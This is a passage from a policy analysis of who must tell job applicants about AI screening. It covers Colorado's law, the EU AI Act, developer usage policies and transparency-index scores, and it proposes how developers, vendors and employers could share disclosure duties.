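Sorted could truthfully write "unknown" for training data if the foundation model's developer hasn't told it what was used. The Colorado General Assembly requires Sorted to notify employers of material updates, including changes to model parameters and default settings, so switching foundation models will usually qualify. But Sorted only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", so the chain could fill a vacancy using an outdated cut-off before it learns of the change.

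The duties cover only the uses for which the vendor marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool. If the chain ranked applicants with a Sorted product meant for scheduling interviews, Sorted would owe it none of these duties.

Until 2030, the attorney general will usually have to give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it needs the equivalent of one extra employee for two days a week.

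Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies to share information. When someone sues for discrimination under state law, courts must divide the fault between vendor and employer, and a contract generally can't make one pay the other's share. An employer is in a better position if it can show that Sorted never mentioned a model swap, so both companies have a reason to put their disclosures in writing.

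The EU's equivalent is Article 13 of the AI Act, which will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Vendors must supply instructions that include the accuracy the employer can expect, the circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", how the tool performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must identify the vendor, but Article 13 doesn't mention the supplier of the model inside the tool. Vendors must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so the record of a rejected applicant's score may be gone if she takes seven months to find a lawyer.

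Under Article 25, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties, unless a contract allocates them differently. Teresa saw only the chain's logo when she applied, but the chain could argue that the logo was on its careers page and not on the scoring tool behind it.

A company also takes on those duties if it repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the chain's HR department used an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, the chain might have to test the chatbot's accuracy, write the instructions and keep the technical documentation for ten years. The chatbot's maker would have to help unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Like Colorado's exemption, this lets a company at the top of the supply chain avoid responsibility, here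 by adding a sentence to its terms.

Article 25 also requires the vendor and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. If Sorted downloaded a free general-purpose model, it would need an agreement with a developer that may not know Sorted exists. The article doesn't specify whether accepting a standard licence would be enough.

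Only the developer's duty to inform the vendor is already in force. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that build on them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. It adds that the Act requires developers to disclose little to the public. An accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. So Sorted should have the developer's documentation today, but for another year the AI Act won't require Sorted to pass any of it to the chain, or the chain to tell Teresa anything about it.

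### What model developers demand by contract

Developers also set rules for their customers, and some of these are stricter than the law. The three largest American developers all restrict the use of their models in hiring, though the wording of their rules differs.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The person the decision is about must be "clearly told that AI was used", but Anthropic's customer doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model.

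OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including in employment. It has no general rule about telling the person affected. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans automated decisions that harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment.

Teresa's rejection shows how much the wording matters. Pressing one button for 950 unread applications might count as supervision, but it is harder to call that a review of 950 decisions, and it almost certainly isn't a meaningful review of each recommendation. Anthropic's rule, read literally, would make the recruiter read all the applications that the ranking was supposed to spare them. A vendor could reply that the model made only one recommendation, the list itself, and that the recruiter reviewed it.

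Anthropic's rule used to be narrower. An older policy required businesses to tell their customers when they used Anthropic's services to inform decisions, but a job applicant isn't obviously a customer. Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update* explained that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses, so Sorted could have argued that they didn't cover a score it sent to a recruiter at another business. The current policy names candidate screening and covers anyone who uses the model for it. It still excludes internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation, so an employer could reject Teresa because of a poor five-line summary without telling her that a model wrote it.

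Two other rules cover more than hiring. Anthropic bars customers from scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent, although it allows fraud checks that people have agreed to. A shop that used Claude to produce Teresa's hidden refund score would therefore have to tell her or get her agreement. Neither Colorado's act nor the chatbot laws would require that. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", which could rule out a hiring tool that scores personality.

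Models that anyone can download are harder to control. Common licences such as MIT and Apache don't restrict what people use the software for. Some developers add a separate policy. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, for example, names automated decisions about employment, housing and insurance. But it lists them under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a company with no such intention could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

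Enforcement is the weak point of all these rules. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer. OpenAI can withdraw access and allows appeals. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Such monitoring can detect a request for malware from the text, but it can't easily detect a missing notice or a recruiter who never looked at the output, because those failures happen after the output has left the developer's systems. Even a developer that found out might hesitate to act. If one of Sorted's 400 customers failed to tell applicants about the tool, cutting off Sorted would also punish the other 399.

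Teresa can't enforce a contract she isn't part of. She could report a breach, but only if she knew which model had scored her.

### How much developers disclose about use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what developers publish. Its third edition (Wan et al., December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's flagship model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

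Thirty-six of the indicators concern what happens after release. Companies met 17.8 of these on average, but scores varied widely by topic. Five of the 36 cover usage data, such as how much people use the model and where. Seven cover impact, including which outside products rely most on the model, and five cover the acceptable use policy and how the company enforces it.

| Developer | Usage data | Impact | Acceptable use policy |
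|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 60% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 80% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 69% |

Developers disclose much more about their usage restrictions than about how customers actually use their models. Anthropic was the only company to meet all five policy indicators, one of which covers enforcement statistics. Such statistics wouldn't necessarily show whether Anthropic had ever acted against a hiring vendor over a missing notice.

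Writer and IBM may know less about how their models are used than readers would guess from their scores. Wan and colleagues now award a point when a company admits that it lacks some information and names whoever holds it. Both companies disclosed that they lacked information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. The rule is sensible because it rewards honesty and identifies who has the missing information. But without that information, even the most transparent developers can't report how many people their models have judged.

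The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several of the others harder to meet. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) does show that companies cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

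Six of the 13 developers, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had no published protocol for versioning and retiring models. Even a willing vendor building on one of their models may struggle to tell an employer which version it is using. None of the 100 indicators covers whether the people a model judges know that it has judged them.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks for assurances before buying. If so, employers could get information from vendors that applicants could not. A chain could refuse to sign until Sorted names its model and promises advance notice of changes, without waiting for a law to require it.

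### Who should speak to Teresa

There are four main ways to divide up the disclosure.

The simplest approach is to have only the deployer inform the person, as the hiring notice laws do. The chain has Teresa's email address and is the only company that can reconsider her application. She gets one message from a company she recognises. But the chain can only pass on what it receives. Suppose nine in ten developers tell vendors about an important change, seven in ten vendors tell employers, and half of employers tell applicants. Then only about 32% of applicants will hear about it, and the other 68% won't know which company failed to pass it on.

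A standard label from the vendor would avoid much of this loss. Sorted would write one page stating what its tool scores, which model it uses, when it last tested the tool and what it found, and every employer would link to it. If 400 employers each paid a lawyer $2,000 to draft a notice instead, they would spend $800,000 describing the same product. Vendors also know the facts first-hand, and applicants could learn to read a consistent format. But a label can describe only the product, so it would be identical for a chain that reads 50 CVs out of 1,000 and a firm that reads every one, which is the difference that matters most to Teresa. Employers might also resist the label, since many pay for a careers page that hides the vendor's name.

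A public register would let regulators, journalists and unions look up which employers use which products, and which products use the same model. In New York, researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for audits that a register could have listed on one page. The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to register, but Teresa wants to know whether a particular employer used a system on her. A register of employers' uses would come closer to answering that. To avoid New York's problem of null compliance, it would also have to list employers that declare they use no such tool. Even a complete register would help Teresa only if she thought to look, and companies would have to keep it up to date. Researchers have found platforms filing inconsistent entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions.

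The last option is for the model developer to tell people directly. A handful of developers supply thousands of products, so they could in principle notify people about a very large number of judgments, including those by employers that would never send a notice. But to write to Teresa, the developer would have to collect personal data about her that it may not have now, which is a poor way to protect her. A message from a company she has never dealt with, about an unnamed job, would also look like a scam. This option would not reach anyone judged by a downloaded model.

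A more modest version might work, in which the developer attaches a reference number to every output. Sorted would store the number, and the chain would include it in the rejection email. If Teresa later sued, her lawyer could ask the developer to confirm which model version produced the score, and the developer wouldn't need to know her name until then. This wouldn't work for downloaded models either, and it would be useful only if developers kept the records long enough.

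The deployer should therefore inform the person, because the alternatives either can't reach her or can't describe her case. The vendor's label and the developer's reference number would make the deployer's message more accurate, and a register would let outsiders check it.

Deployers also need to pass information back to vendors. If Teresa's complaint reveals that the platform garbles dates in two-column CVs and the chain doesn't tell Sorted, the platform will keep undercounting the experience of other employers' applicants. Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, inform the vendor. Colorado's act has no similar requirement for employers to report mistakes.

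The table shows who should tell whom, using hiring as the example. "Proposed" means that none of the laws or policies described here requires the disclosure.

| Who | What it should tell | To whom | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model can do and where it fails | Vendors | Before they build on it | Required now in the EU |
| Model developer | A reference number and the exact version | Vendors | With every output | Proposed |
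| Model developer | How many customers use the model to assess people, and how often it penalises breaches of its rules | The public | Every year | Proposed |
| Vendor | Intended uses, known limits and instructions | Employers | Before first use | Required from 1 January 2027 in Colorado and 2 December 2027 in the EU |
| Vendor | A change of model or another material update | Employers | Before the change | Proposed; Colorado will require notice only "within a reasonable time" |
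| Vendor | A standard label with the model's name and test results | The public, through a register | At launch and after each change | Proposed |
| Employer | That a model will score applicants | Every applicant | Before scoring | Required now in New York City for covered tools, and in job advertisements in Ontario; from 1 January 2027 in Colorado |
| Employer | That AI helped to produce the decision | The person it concerns | No set time | Required by Anthropic's policy when the tool uses its models |
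| Employer | What part the model played | Rejected applicants | Within 30 days | Required from 1 January 2027 in Colorado |
| Employer | The main reason for the score, and whether anyone read the CV | Rejected applicants | With the rejection | Proposed, partly in Colorado's draft rules |
| Employer | Mistakes that applicants or recruiters find | The vendor | As soon as it confirms them | Proposed; the EU will require some reporting from 2 December 2027 |
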